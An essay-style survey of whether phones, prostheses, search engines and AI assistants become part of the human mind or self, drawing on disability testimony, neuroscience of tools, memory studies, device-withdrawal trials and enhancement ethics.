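People's choices are better evidence than their stated preferences, if we can work out what their options were. In *The Post-Productive Economy*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues against Gordon that millions of people have chosen option B. He had stayed with farmers in Yunnan, in south-west China, whose three-storey houses had no toilets, running water or mains electricity, though the families had mobile phones and charged them from solar panels. Gordon replied that phones are cheap and that a toilet is useless until someone lays the pipes. He added that ordinary mobile phones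 existed in 2002, so option A would let the farmers keep theirs. He is right about the date, so the farmers hadn't chosen between his two options. But the lack of pipes doesn't explain why families who could build such large houses didn't dig an outhouse, which needs no pipes.

People also make real choices about hearing. Kennedy, a deaf professor of rhetoric at Syracuse University, reports in *Becoming Cyborg* that the adoption rate for hearing aids was 39.1 percent in 2022, up from 30.2 percent in 2015. Most people who could hear better with a device go without one, though cost and embarrassment surely explain some of this. People who agreed to block mobile internet for two weeks ended up feeling better, which few of them would have predicted from the price they put on it.

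### How much of the choice is about medicine

Health economists turn answers like those in the British survey into a score, where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health. *Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration* gives the example of someone who expects to live 20 more years and would give up 10 of them to be in perfect health, so her condition scores 0.5. By the same method, life without hearing scores 6.8 divided by 10, or 0.68, which means deafness reduces quality of life by 32 percent.

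An American of 40 can expect to live about 40 more years. If she gives up her hearing, those years are worth 0.68 × 40, or 27.2 years of perfect health, so she loses 12.8. If she gives up the technology, she faces roughly the death rates of the 1920s, when an American of 40 could expect about 30 more years. She loses about 10 years, not counting the loss of phones and computers.

So living longer provides nearly four-fifths of the benefit technology would need to be worth as much to her as hearing. The century's other inventions, from television to the internet, would make up the difference if they made her remaining 30 years about 9 percent better. The result is similar for a newborn. Gordon gives recent American life expectancy as 79, and in the mid-1920s it was about 58, so a baby would lose 21 years by giving up the technology and the equivalent of about 25 years of health by being deaf.

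The estimate is rough, and ten years is probably too high. Some of the gain came from things that existed by 1926 but took time to reach everybody, or from changes like the decline of smoking. Gordon says that life expectancy rose three times as fast in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second, and credits clean water, refrigeration and the disappearance of horses from the streets. If newer inventions account for only five of the ten years, their other benefits have to make her life about 22 percent better to justify giving up her hearing. But if she values hearing as people with a family history of sensory impairment do, deafness scores 0.81, her 40 deaf years are worth 32.4 hearing years, and she should give up her hearing for the extra ten years alone.

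A century of technology includes penicillin, which nobody considers a sense organ. To test whether phones and computers are as valuable as a sense, one would have to let her keep modern medicine in both cases. The remaining technology would then have to be worth the full 32 percent of her quality of life. It may be for some people, but preferring to keep the whole century's technology doesn't show that.

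The answer also depends on the cutoff date. Giving up the technology of the last 150 years would mean losing clean running water too, which makes the choice easier for nearly everyone. If people had to give up only technology newer than 2002, hardly anyone would choose deafness, judging by Gordon's audiences and the surveys about phones. It would be strange if the cutoff year in the question determined whether our bodies had acquired a new part.

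### Valuing a thing and having it as a part

The parts argument fails at its fourth premise, whatever people would choose. Food and children matter more to a person than her hearing does, but they aren't part of her. Something can need a thing that isn't part of it, as the heart needs the air in the room. If caring about something as much as one's hearing made it a part, a pet would be part of one person in five in Herz and Bajec's survey. The premise's converse fails too. Most of these people would give up a little toe to save their sense of smell, but the toe is still part of them.

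Someone could weaken the premise and say that the preference is only evidence of parthood. But we would expect people to hate losing their phones just as much if phones were very useful objects that worked nothing like a sense as if they did work like one. Defenders of the extended mind and of embedded cognition both predict that people will pay a great deal to keep their search engines, so we can't use the price to decide which of them is right.

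Some people who live with medical devices decide who counts as a cyborg by how much a person would lose without their device. Kennedy describes the view of Jillian Weise, a writer with a computerised prosthetic leg. Weise calls able-bodied people who choose to wear gadgets "tryborgs" because they can take them off whenever they like. When her leg's battery fails, her knee stiffens and she walks like a penguin. Kennedy finds "tryborg" a useful word but thinks the distinction is less sharp. An old man who lives alone could take off the smartwatch he wears so that someone will know if he falls, but he would lose more than a weekend runner would.

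That is a sensible way to decide whose devices need protecting, and it explains why comparing a phone to a leg can annoy people with prosthetic legs, but it still measures dependence. Kennedy's other reason for calling herself a cyborg is better. She has worn hearing aids about sixteen hours a day for nearly half a century. Her brain has adapted to their sound, and the software in her current pair adjusts to the places she goes and the voices she hears. This is close to what Halpin calls dovetailing, and it would be true even if she cared little for her hearing aids. When she passed them round a seminar and asked whether she was a cyborg, none of the students was comfortable saying she definitely was.

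### Losing it alone or losing it together

The thought experiment doesn't specify whether you alone lose the technology or everybody does. If only you lose it, you live in today's world without a phone, a bank card or any job that involves a computer, while your friends go on messaging each other. If everyone loses it, your friends write letters too, but billions of people could starve. The world's population has grown from about two billion in the 1920s to more than eight billion now, and feeding them depends on crops, machines and transport that didn't exist then. Choosing deafness to prevent mass starvation would be ordinary decency, and it wouldn't be evidence about the boundaries of your body.

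How disabling deafness is also depends on other people. On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, inherited deafness was so common in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries that many hearing people learned to sign. The anthropologist Nora Ellen Groce interviewed elderly islanders who remembered those days and found that they hadn't thought of their deaf neighbours as handicapped.

Savulescu, Douglas and Persson, in *Autonomy and the Ethics of Biological Behaviour Modification*, imagine the same thing happening with an implant. By 2100 the mobile phone has become the iPhone 10EEE, which people control by thinking. It is so useful that every parent has one implanted in their children's earlobes. People without one can't communicate well enough to keep up, and others come to see them as disabled, "the deaf and blind of their generation". Governments then start implanting the device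 in all newborns to secure their human rights.

The people who lack the implant have bodies like ours, and they count as disabled only because everyone else can now do something more. This is plausible, and a mild form of it is already happening to people without smartphones, who find it harder to park, bank or board a plane. But it doesn't support the parts argument. Someone who can't read is at a great disadvantage in a country where everybody else can, yet nobody concludes that books are organs. The implant may well be part of its wearers, because of how it is connected to their brains. If so, it was already part of the first child who had one, when going without it was no handicap.

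Giving up a century of technology would also mean giving up hearing devices. Richard Vigilante writes in The Free Press that tumours on his auditory nerve left him with only 6 percent of his hearing in each ear, even with good hearing aids. Surgeons used a "gamma knife", which aims crossing beams of radiation, to remove those tumours and another that threatened his optic nerve, and he then got cochlear implants. Without the last hundred years of technology, he would lose his hearing and perhaps his sight as well. Kennedy would also lose all hearing without it.

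The overlap affects hearing people too. Someone who chose deafness today would still have captions, text messages, video calls for signing and perhaps a cochlear implant, unless the rules forbade it. So part of the reason to keep the technology is that it makes up for lost hearing. A person who reasons this way treats technology as a substitute for a sense, which is different from already having it as a sense.

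### Whether deafness is a loss

Both arguments assume that hearing is so valuable that only something momentous could outweigh it. Many deaf people dispute this. Kennedy distinguishes physiological deafness, like her own, from cultural Deafness, often written with a capital letter, which describes people who sign and live partly within a Deaf community. Some scholars use the term *Deaf gain* for the idea that deafness is a way of being in the world that brings valuable perceptions and insights.

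The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes developed a general version of this view in *The Minority Body* (2016). She holds that physical disability is a *mere difference*, comparable to being gay. It makes someone's life unusual, and harder where other people are prejudiced or careless, but it doesn't by itself make the life worse overall. Barnes accepts that a disability can be bad in particular ways. A deaf woman can't hear her daughter sing, for example. But every kind of life rules out some good things, and hers may include others, such as fluency in a sign language and the friendships it brings. Barnes also thinks we should believe disabled people who say they are glad to be as they are, just as we believe other people about their own lives.

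Testimony about deafness and cochlear implants is mixed. Rebecca Knill, in her TED talk *How technology has changed what it's like to be deaf*, says that when she got a cochlear implant in 2003, part of her wanted to go completely deaf instead, and that complete silence is "very addictive". She recalls that some in Deaf culture saw implants as equivalent to changing one's skin colour. The writer s.g., in *I'm thinking about cochlear implants*, has worn an implant only on select occasions for nearly two years, and reports that a world without sound is also a world without noise. By contrast, WNYC Studios' *A Deaf Composer Holds Out for Science* profiles Jay, a composer who gradually lost his hearing over 15 years. He stopped feeling safe on the street and could no longer follow conversation at a dinner party. He still had a little hearing at the very bottom of the scale, which an implant would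 probably have destroyed.

These accounts are compatible, because being deaf is different from becoming deaf. Barnes can say that a deaf life is as good as a hearing one and still allow that going deaf at 50 is a disaster for a composer. The thought experiment is about becoming deaf, so her view doesn't show that the loss would be small. But it suggests that much of the loss comes from the change, which people get through, and that hearing people who imagine it probably exaggerate how long the pain would last.

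The more a person believes she could learn to sign and be happy without hearing, the less her answer can support either argument. If she gives up her hearing for that reason, she isn't making a terrible sacrifice to keep technology.

### Whether an implant would change people less

The objection about food and pets doesn't affect the change argument, which doesn't assume that technology is part of anybody. The argument's weakest steps are the inferences from what people prefer to how much they would change. A preference reflects how bad a loss would be, and a small change can be worse than a large one. Many people would rather move to another country and learn its language, which would change nearly everything about their lives, than lose a thumb.

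The third premise, that gaining something changes a person as much as losing it would, is also doubtful. A woman in 1926 had no antibiotics or television, but she didn't live like someone who had lost a sense. She knew how to do without what hadn't been invented, and everyone around her did too. If her great-granddaughter lost those inventions, she would have none of those skills. People generally demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that this gap can be very large for free online services. Most people alive today were also born into much of this technology, so it shaped them from the start rather than changing them from something else.

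How much an implant would change someone depends on the implant. The conclusion may well be right for existing implants, though the argument for it is poor. A cochlear implant restores part of one sense, and the last century's medicine and communications have probably changed most lives more than that. Michael Chorost, who hears through implants, has argued from his own case that something like a BlackBerry in the head would be "not so strange" for a lot of people. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books replies that this is an assumption and hardly an argument, because surgeons gave Chorost his implants to fix a deficit. The objection seems fair, because his experience of having a computer restore his hearing tells us little about what it would be like to gain an ability people have never had.

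Later in the story, a government finds a way to hack the earlobe phones' network, detect when someone has formed a firm intention to murder, and alter the intention before she can act on it. She never finds out, and it seems to her that she has changed her mind. Asking whether she would rather lose her hearing would be the wrong way to measure this effect on her.

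## What happens in the brain and in behaviour

How much people value a device doesn't show how it has affected them. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied the effects more directly. They have examined how the brain handles tools and artificial limbs, and have taken phones and software away from people to see what changes. The results are clearest for the simplest tools.

### A tap on a stick

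In 2018 Luke Miller, Alessandro Farnè and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people holding one end of a wooden rod can tell accurately where along its length something has hit it, much as they can with a touch on their skin. The rod has no nerves, so the hand has to get this information from vibrations in the wood. When something strikes the rod, it vibrates in several patterns at once, and the strength of each pattern depends on where the blow lands, just as a guitar string sounds different when you pluck it near the bridge. Miller's team modelled the touch receptors in the hand and found that the receptors could quickly turn this mixture into a signal of the location. The team compared the rod to a rat's whisker.

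William James noticed something similar in the nineteenth century, writing that a draughtsman seems to feel "the point of his pencil". According to *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions* (2026), people can locate touches precisely along the whole length of a rod, not only at its tip.

The brain may use the same method to locate touch on rods and arms. *A Somatosensory Computation That Unifies Limbs and Tools* (2023) proposes that it estimates how far a touch is from each end and combines the two estimates, relying more on the nearer end because estimates get less precise with distance. Suppose each estimate is typically off by 1 centimetre plus a tenth of the distance. For a tap 10 centimetres from the handle of a metre-long rod, the estimate from the handle is off by about 2 centimetres, the one from the tip by about 10, and the best combination by about 2. For a tap in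 the middle, both estimates are off by about 6 centimetres and the combination by a little over 4. People should therefore locate touch best near the ends and worst in the middle, and they do on both rods and limbs.

Tools also affect how the brain represents the space around the body. Sandberg (2021), in *Post-Human Design*, describes experiments on monkeys that learned to pull in food with a rake. Some neurons respond both to touch on the hand and to the sight of things near it. While the monkeys used the rake, these neurons began responding to things near any part of the rake, but not when the monkeys merely held it.

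Defenders of the extended mind can draw considerable support from these experiments. The wood vibrates differently depending on where it is tapped, before any nerve fires, and the brain then treats the rod much as it treats an arm. Proponents of embedded cognition will answer that the rod only shapes a signal, as the walls of a house shape the sound of a slammed door. You can often tell from the sound which door it was, but the walls aren't part of your hearing. The experiments make it reasonable to say that a rod in use extends the sense of touch, but they provide little evidence about notebooks or phones, which few people use to feel other objects.

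### Artificial hands

If the brain treats any device as a body part, an artificial hand seems the most likely candidate. Many engineers assume that people reject artificial arms because the arms don't feel like part of the body. Only about 45 percent of people who have lost an arm choose to use an artificial one regularly.

Early evidence suggested that the brain treats artificial limbs as hands. *Artificial limb representation in amputees* (2018) reports that people who used an artificial limb more in daily life had stronger responses to pictures of such limbs in the parts of the visual cortex that respond most to hands. But those areas overlap with ones that respond to tools, so a strong response could mean that the brain treats the limb as a hand, a tool or something else.

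Maimon-Mor and Makin (2020), in *Is an artificial limb embodied as a hand?*, looked at the pattern of the brain's response as well as its strength. They scanned the brains of 32 people missing a hand and 24 people with two hands as the participants viewed pictures of hands, tools, lifelike artificial hands and gripping devices such as hooks. They then calculated how similar the responses to the different kinds of picture were.

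In people with two hands, the brain responded to lifelike artificial hands much as it did to real hands, and to hooks much as it did to tools. In people with one hand, the responses to the two kinds of artificial limb resembled each other more than they resembled the responses to either hands or tools. This separate "prosthesis" category was clearer in people who used their artificial limb more (correlation 0.43), but how hand-like the response was had almost no correlation with use (-0.03). Most of the one-handed group also saw pictures of their own artificial limb, and their brains distinguished it from a hand more sharply than two-handed people's brains distinguished a similar device from a hand.

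This is evidence against the theory that people adopt a device by coming to see it as the part it replaces. Maimon-Mor and Makin compare their result to a study of people who had played Pokémon games as children, whose visual cortex responded distinctively to the characters. The characters are not part of those people, so a special category in the brain is weak evidence that something is part of its owner.

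The result is also weak evidence against the idea that the brain treats an artificial limb as part of the body. The brain doesn't represent a foot as a hand, and Maimon-Mor and Makin point out that it might represent an artificial limb as some other kind of body part. They tested only how people's brains respond to still pictures, and other brain areas may treat the limb differently when its owner is reaching for a cup.

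Makin's group has also studied the Third Thumb, an extra robotic thumb designed by Dani Clode. It is worn on the side of the hand opposite the natural thumb, and the wearer controls it by pressing down with the big toes. In a study published in 2021, Paulina Kieliba, Clode, Makin and colleagues trained 20 people to use it for five days, while 10 others wore a version that didn't move. The trained group learned to pick up several balls or wine glasses with one hand, and came to feel more strongly that the thumb was part of their body. Brain scans before and after showed that the patterns of activity for the individual fingers of that hand had become less distinct from one another. When the researchers scanned some of the participants again a week later, the change had subsided.

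In a 2024 study, Clode and colleagues let 596 visitors to a science exhibition, aged 3 to 96, try the Third Thumb, and 98 percent managed to move objects with it within a minute. This supports Clark's view that human brains readily incorporate new equipment. But wearers also use their own fingers in new ways, which could by itself explain the change in the brain scans. Learning the violin also changes how the brain represents the fingers, without making the violin part of the body.

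### Memory and search engines

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published the four best-known experiments on memory and the internet in *Science* in 2011. Wegner had earlier introduced the idea of *transactive memory*, in which couples and colleagues divide up what to remember and rely on each other for the rest, as John Wooden relied on Nell for names. The three suggested that people had come to use the internet as this kind of partner.

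In one experiment, people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and the other half believed it would erase it. The second group remembered more. In another experiment, people saw which of six folders the computer had saved each statement in. They later recalled the correct folder for 49 percent of the statements, but only 23 percent of the statements themselves. The folder test was easier, though, because the researchers reminded people of a statement before asking for its folder but gave no reminders when asking for the statements. Someone guessing among six folders would also be right 17 percent of the time.

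The British Psychological Society pointed out soon afterwards that the research hadn't involved the internet, and that people might have behaved the same way with notebooks or friends. That seems right, and it counts against the idea that the internet has done something new to memory. It doesn't damage the case for extended minds, since the original example there was a notebook.

Sparrow and colleagues' first experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. After a block of easy or hard trivia questions, 46 students saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to indicate the colour. A word that is already on someone's mind tends to distract them from its colour and slow their response. The students responded more slowly to computer words like "Google" than to other words, especially after the hard questions.

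This experiment failed to replicate. A team including Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) reports that eight failed and that the effects were on average about half their original size. Sparrow objected that the replication showed people the same words several times and used computer words from 2006, when she collected the original data.

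Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, repeated the experiment in German, taking Sparrow's criticisms into account. He used newer words, such as "WhatsApp" and "hotspot", and showed each one once. After easy questions, the 89 people he analysed took an average of 830 milliseconds to respond to ordinary words and 901 to internet words. After hard questions, they took 825 and 821. He therefore did not find the slowing that Sparrow's team had found after hard questions, and the data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

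The finding that people remember less of what they expect a computer to keep has held up better, but only under certain conditions. Schooler and Storm found in 2021 that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information only when they had reason to trust the saving process. This fits Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic trust, but it is also simply sensible behaviour. *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall* (2025) describes work by Megan Kelly and Evan Risko in which people who expected to lose their notes put more effort into studying, while those who expected to keep their notes relied on them. This is *cognitive offloading*, using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. Embedded cognition and the extended mind predict it equally well.

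*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles with about 31,000 participants. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations for behaviour and 0.91 for how highly people rate their own minds, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For direct measures of cognition the average was 0.56, but the range of uncertainty included zero. The analysis deserves little weight because it combines studies of quite different things, such as reading an exam on a screen instead of on paper, and one of its effects was 4.38 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. It also left out unpublished studies, which are more likely to have found no effect.

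None of this shows lasting damage to memory. In a 2025 analysis of 57 studies covering more than 411,000 older adults, Jared Benge and Michael Scullin found that those who used digital technology had 58 percent lower odds of cognitive impairment. People in cognitive decline probably give up computers, which would explain some of the difference, but if phones damaged memory, one would expect the opposite result.

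### Taking credit for what Google knows

In 2021, Adrian Ward, a marketing professor at the University of Texas at Austin, published eight experiments testing whether people can tell their own knowledge from information they find online.

In the first experiment, people answered ten general-knowledge questions, some with Google and some without. Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are* reports that the Google users got more answers right but were also more confident in their own memory. In later experiments, Google users predicted that they would do better on a second test without any help. They did no better than the others, according to *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge* (Reynolds, 2021).

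The illusion largely disappeared when people had to write down their own answer before searching, and when Ward used a version of Google that took 25 seconds to show results. Sanchez (2022), in *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, found that using Google made no difference with easy questions, presumably because people already know whether they can answer them.

In the last experiment, some people used Google to answer 50 questions and others got a direct link to the relevant Wikipedia page. They later saw the same questions mixed with 20 new ones, and had to say which they had answered from their own knowledge and which from the internet. Google users were more likely to say that an answer they had found online came from their own knowledge. Wikipedia pages surround a fact with other material, which may help people remember where they read it.

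Ward's results are the best experimental evidence for transparency, at least for search. The illusion broke under roughly the conditions Clark and Chalmers would expect to matter, because a slow or effortful search is less like remembering. If online information can count among a person's beliefs, Ward's participants had some reason to rate their memory highly, since they usually have Google with them.

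People expected to do well without Google and didn't, so a critic can argue that they mistook the search engine's abilities for their own. A defender of the extended mind can answer that Inga would also be wrong if she expected to do as well after a head injury as before it. The failed prediction shows only that people misjudged what they could do without the search engine, and both sides agree that they can do less.

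A better reply is that people make similar mistakes about things that clearly aren't part of them. *Too humble for words* (2023) describes research in which people said they could explain a natural phenomenon better when told that experts understood it. Those experts hadn't become part of anyone's mind, so people's confusion about the source of their knowledge can't show that the source is part of them.

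AI assistants may cause less of this confusion. *Mind or Machine?* reports that using a search engine raised people's opinion of their own minds, but looking something up with a digital agent didn't. An assistant that answers like a person may remind users that the answer came from someone or something else. If so, a chatbot is easier to use than a search engine but less transparent.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

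In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev, Ward and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone owners who agreed to install an app that blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online with a computer. Half began at once and the others two weeks later, so the researchers could compare people with and without the block.

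Average daily phone use in the first group fell from 314 minutes to 161. Their well-being improved by 0.46 standard deviations, their mental health by 0.57, and their score on a test of sustained attention by 0.24. In the attention test, people watched pictures of cities and mountains and pressed a key only for cities. The gain in attention was about as large as the usual decline over ten years of ageing. The waiting group didn't change, and then improved by similar amounts when its turn came. People spent more time exercising, being outdoors and seeing others in person, which seems to explain part of the improvement in mood but not the improvement in attention.

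Some of the figures are less striking than they sound. Castelo and colleagues say that 91 percent of participants improved on at least one of the three measures. But in the waiting group, 47 percent improved on well-being, 52 percent on mental health and 46 percent on attention, through ordinary ups and downs. If improvements on the three measures were unrelated, 86 percent of the waiting group would have improved on at least one. Comparing the effect on depression with that of antidepressants is also misleading, because control groups in drug trials get a placebo, while this one just waited.

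The trial has other limits as evidence about people in general. Only 119 of the 467 participants kept the block on for at least ten days, and 83 percent had said at the start that they were motivated to use their phones less. They knew what the study was about, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Expectations are less likely to affect the attention test, though participants could have tried harder on it. The effect is probably real for people who already want to cut down.

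Losing a sense doesn't usually make people feel better within two weeks, and the British adults in the earlier survey would have given up years of life to avoid deafness. If the phone were like a sense, one might expect the participants to have felt impaired.

But the comparison is unfair, because the participants kept the internet on their computers and still used their phones for more than two and a half hours a day. The trial was more like wearing earplugs, which people do to concentrate, than going deaf. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* (2024) describes a German trial in which some people gave up their smartphones for a week and others used them for an hour less each day. Both groups felt better, but the benefits were stronger and lasted longer for those who only cut down. People apparently want to use their phones less rather than give them up, just as most people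 want less noise rather than total silence.

People can also feel better after losing something that was part of them. Removing an inflamed appendix makes people feel better, and someone with obsessive thoughts would be happier without them, although they are certainly in her mind. So the trial is good evidence against the claim that constant internet access is as valuable as a sense, at least to people who worry about their phone use, but it isn't evidence about what their minds consist of.

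In 2006 Anders Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford, attended a conference in Beijing, where the authorities were blocking Wikipedia. When pages failed to load, he realised that he had been checking Wikipedia almost constantly while he worked, without noticing. He writes that when he can reach it smoothly, "it feels like my knowledge". He counts Wikipedia as part of his *exoself*, his term for systems that cooperate with the self and extend the mind and body.

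His story illustrates transparency well, because he noticed the habit only when it failed. But it is one person's recollection, and habits can be unconscious without involving anything that is part of us. People flick light switches during a power cut, sometimes several times, though the switches are not part of them. Sandberg thinks defenders of the extended mind would presumably count Wikipedia as part of his memory. Clark and Chalmers might not, since he had never read many of the pages before and so can't have endorsed what they say. Sandberg leaves open whether thinking takes place outside the head.

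The two cases are compatible because they involve different uses of the internet. Sandberg missed Wikipedia, which he used for his work, while many of the people in the trial wanted to be rid of feeds and videos. A phone provides both, so losing a phone may not affect everyone the same way.

### When the AI assistant goes away

Researchers have begun to do the same with AI, usually by comparing people who have lost an assistant with people who never had one.

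Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published the largest such experiment on learning in 2025. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics in class. Some had only their books and notes, some had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some had a tutoring version that used teachers' guidance to give hints without the answers. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those with only books and notes, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. Then everyone took an exam without AI. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think it had hurt them.

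Many of them had apparently asked for the answers. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin at the AI company Anthropic found a similar difference among programmers in a 2026 study. They had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without the assistant, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations did better than those who just had the assistant write the code.

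Using AI can also improve people's own skills. In 2025, Benjamin Lira, Angela Duckworth and colleagues found that people who had practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better ones without it than people who had practised alone. They had learned from the good examples they saw, as people do from books.

In a smaller experiment, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with nothing. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. When nine of the ChatGPT users later wrote without it, electrical recordings from their scalps showed weaker coordination between brain regions than in people who had practised unaided. Nine people is a very small sample, and it isn't clear what the recordings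 imply about ability. The trouble with quoting is easier to interpret, and suggests that people may not absorb a text they produce with a chatbot as well as one they write themselves.

These were all beginners or people doing a one-off task. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that doctors may also lose a skill they already have. It covered four centres in Poland that began using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI.

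The most likely explanation is that the doctors had got used to the software pointing things out and had become less watchful. But the study didn't randomize exposure to AI, and the doctors were busier in the second period. They did 1,382 colonoscopies, up from 795 in the first, and doctors miss more when they hurry. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Something other than dependence on the software may therefore have lowered detection in both groups.

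Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, judge that worries about long-term harm from offloading are still mainly speculative. That is fair for memory and navigation, but the Turkish experiment is solid evidence of harm over a few weeks when people let AI do the work they were supposed to be learning to do.

### Why the drop in performance doesn't decide it

Both sides in the philosophical dispute can explain all of these results. On the extended view, the students and doctors did worse because they had lost part of the system that did their thinking, and on the embedded view, because they had lost something their thinking relied on.

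The size of the drop doesn't show that the tool was part of the person, because people can badly need things that aren't part of them. The fact that some people ended up worse off than if they had never had the tool doesn't show this either. Someone who drives everywhere may find that her legs have weakened, but nobody takes this as evidence that the car was part of her.

Florean and colleagues give another reason why losing a tool can hurt performance. They had 137 students plan routes on maps, some with a pen to mark the map and some without, and then took the pen away or provided one. They predicted that losing the pen would harm performance more than gaining it would help. With the places marked, a planner can more or less see a good route. Without marks, she has to remember the places and work out the route piece by piece, but if she is used to seeing the route, she may keep trying to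 do so. She would then do worse because her strategy no longer works, whether the pen had been part of her thinking or an aid to it.

The result is just as hard to interpret when performance doesn't drop. The students who lost the AI tutor did as well as those who had never had it, but the tutor could still have been part of their thinking while they used it. In Smart and colleagues' version of the Inga example, she could have managed without her notebook, but they still count it as part of her mind when it guides her.

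Experiments are more useful for testing whether a device meets the conditions that philosophers have proposed. Ward's experiment with a slow search engine is relevant to easy access, and Schooler and Storm's work is relevant to trust. Such studies could eventually show that a particular woman uses her phone exactly as Otto uses his notebook. Adams and Aizawa would accept that finding but still deny that the phone or the notebook is part of the mind, because they would say that she and Otto are only skilled at looking things up.

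## Whether technology is now changing human life in a new way

People can agree on everything phones and AI assistants do to memory and skill and still disagree about whether any of it is new. On the continuity view, these devices belong to the same series as speech, farming and print. Opponents think at least one present or coming technology differs in kind from earlier ones.

Taken literally, the phrase "more of what came before" can fit a technology or not, depending on how broadly the technology is described. A hydrogen bomb is more of the same if it is described as a way of killing people at a distance, since a spear is one too. Described narrowly enough, even the zip broke with all earlier history, because nobody had closed a jacket that way before. The size of a change doesn't settle the matter either. Cooling a pond from 20 degrees to 1 changes its temperature much more than cooling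 it from 1 degree to minus 5, but only the smaller change freezes it. So a difference in kind can come at the end of a long run of small steps.

It is more useful to ask whether the lessons of earlier changes still apply. Someone deciding whether to allow a drug that improves memory might look at what happened when people learned to read. Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, call the assumption behind this comparison the *Relevance Thesis*. It holds that new biomedical ways of improving people are similar enough to traditional ones that debates about the traditional ones are relevant to the new ones. Calling a change one of kind, then, means saying that the old cases are no longer a good guide.

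People who think this has happened, or soon will, point to various features of new technology:

- It alters the body or the genes.
- It can't be undone.
- It comes faster than a generation can adapt.
- It acts by its own judgement.
- Someone other than the user controls it.
- It changes what people value, and so the standards by which they judge the result.

None of these marks a break now if earlier technologies had it too.

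### The case that nothing new is happening

Levy (2004), in *Cyborgs-R-Us*, argues that merging with machines deserves neither the fear nor the excitement it arouses, because humans are already cyborgs. He begins with Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which a god offers writing to King Thamus. The king refuses it because he thinks it would make people's memories waste away and let them seem wise without being wise. People have since raised similar objections to calculators and spell-checkers. Levy grants that calculators break and that practicing arithmetic may help people think. But he believes the deeper fear assumes that the human mind was complete before technology arrived, and he denies that it ever was.

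Levy borrows an example from Clark. Chimpanzees can tell whether two objects are the same or different, but only those that have learned to link one physical token with "same" and another with "different" can sort pairs of pairs, putting two cups with two shoes because both pairs match. The tokens turn a hard comparison into an easy one, and Levy thinks words do the same for people. On this view, humans have been cyborgs at least since they began to speak, and Kevin Warwick, who called himself the first cyborg, was "out by about 100,000 years".

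This is also a reason to be less excited. If people take in tools so easily, Levy asks, why build infrared vision into your head when you could carry binoculars that provide it? He adds that having a dictionary projected onto your retina wouldn't mean you knew the words in it, because knowing a word means having the skill to use it.

That is a good reply to anyone who fears implants simply because they would make people part machine, but it is a weaker forecast, because it assumes that new devices will do roughly what a person could do with something in her pocket. Levy expects the speed of computers to transform what people can do in ways hard to imagine, which doesn't fit well with his conclusion that the dangers and benefits are of a familiar kind.

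The philosopher Allen Buchanan defines an enhancement as any human action that improves a normal capacity or produces a new one, according to Swan (2011), *Better Than Human*, a review of his book of that name. Literacy, numeracy, science and farming all qualify, and they are much bigger enhancements than anything drugs now offer. A pill might keep a student alert for an evening, while writing lets her learn from people who died two thousand years ago. Buchanan uses the term "BME exceptionalism" for the idea that an enhancement belongs in a separate moral category just because it is biomedical. Asked about human nature in Andersen (2012), *Get Ready For Cognitive Enhancement*, he said that an alien observer would notice how concerned humans are with improving their capacities, but he also warned that appeals to human nature are tricky on either side of the debate.

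Jefferson and colleagues list the features besides size that Buchanan finds in both old and new enhancements. Both can have irreversible effects, including genetic effects on later generations. Both can also change which abilities count as normal, and both can be unfair. Farming is the best example. People in several dairying regions evolved the ability to digest milk as adults, and most people would now starve if everyone went back to hunting and gathering.

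*Human Enhancement Ethics* points out that if the word "enhancement" covers shoes, tea, sleep and forklifts, it can't mark out a distinctive set of ethical questions. This isn't a problem for supporters of enhancement, who think there is no such set, but critics need a narrower definition.

The sociologist Nicholas Christakis argues that "there is no new self" because people still have the same brains. Answering the same Edge question as Terence Koh, he sorts brain enhancers by whether they are hardware or software and whether they are inside or outside the body. Cochlear implants are internal hardware, education is internal software, and the internet is external software. He learned calculus, which would have astonished mathematicians a few centuries earlier, with the same brain that people have had for millennia. He also notes that the basic unit of the Roman army had 120 to 130 men and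 that a modern company is about the same size, although armies have gone from signal fires to radar. He concludes that group size is limited by people's ability to keep track of one another, which technology hasn't improved.

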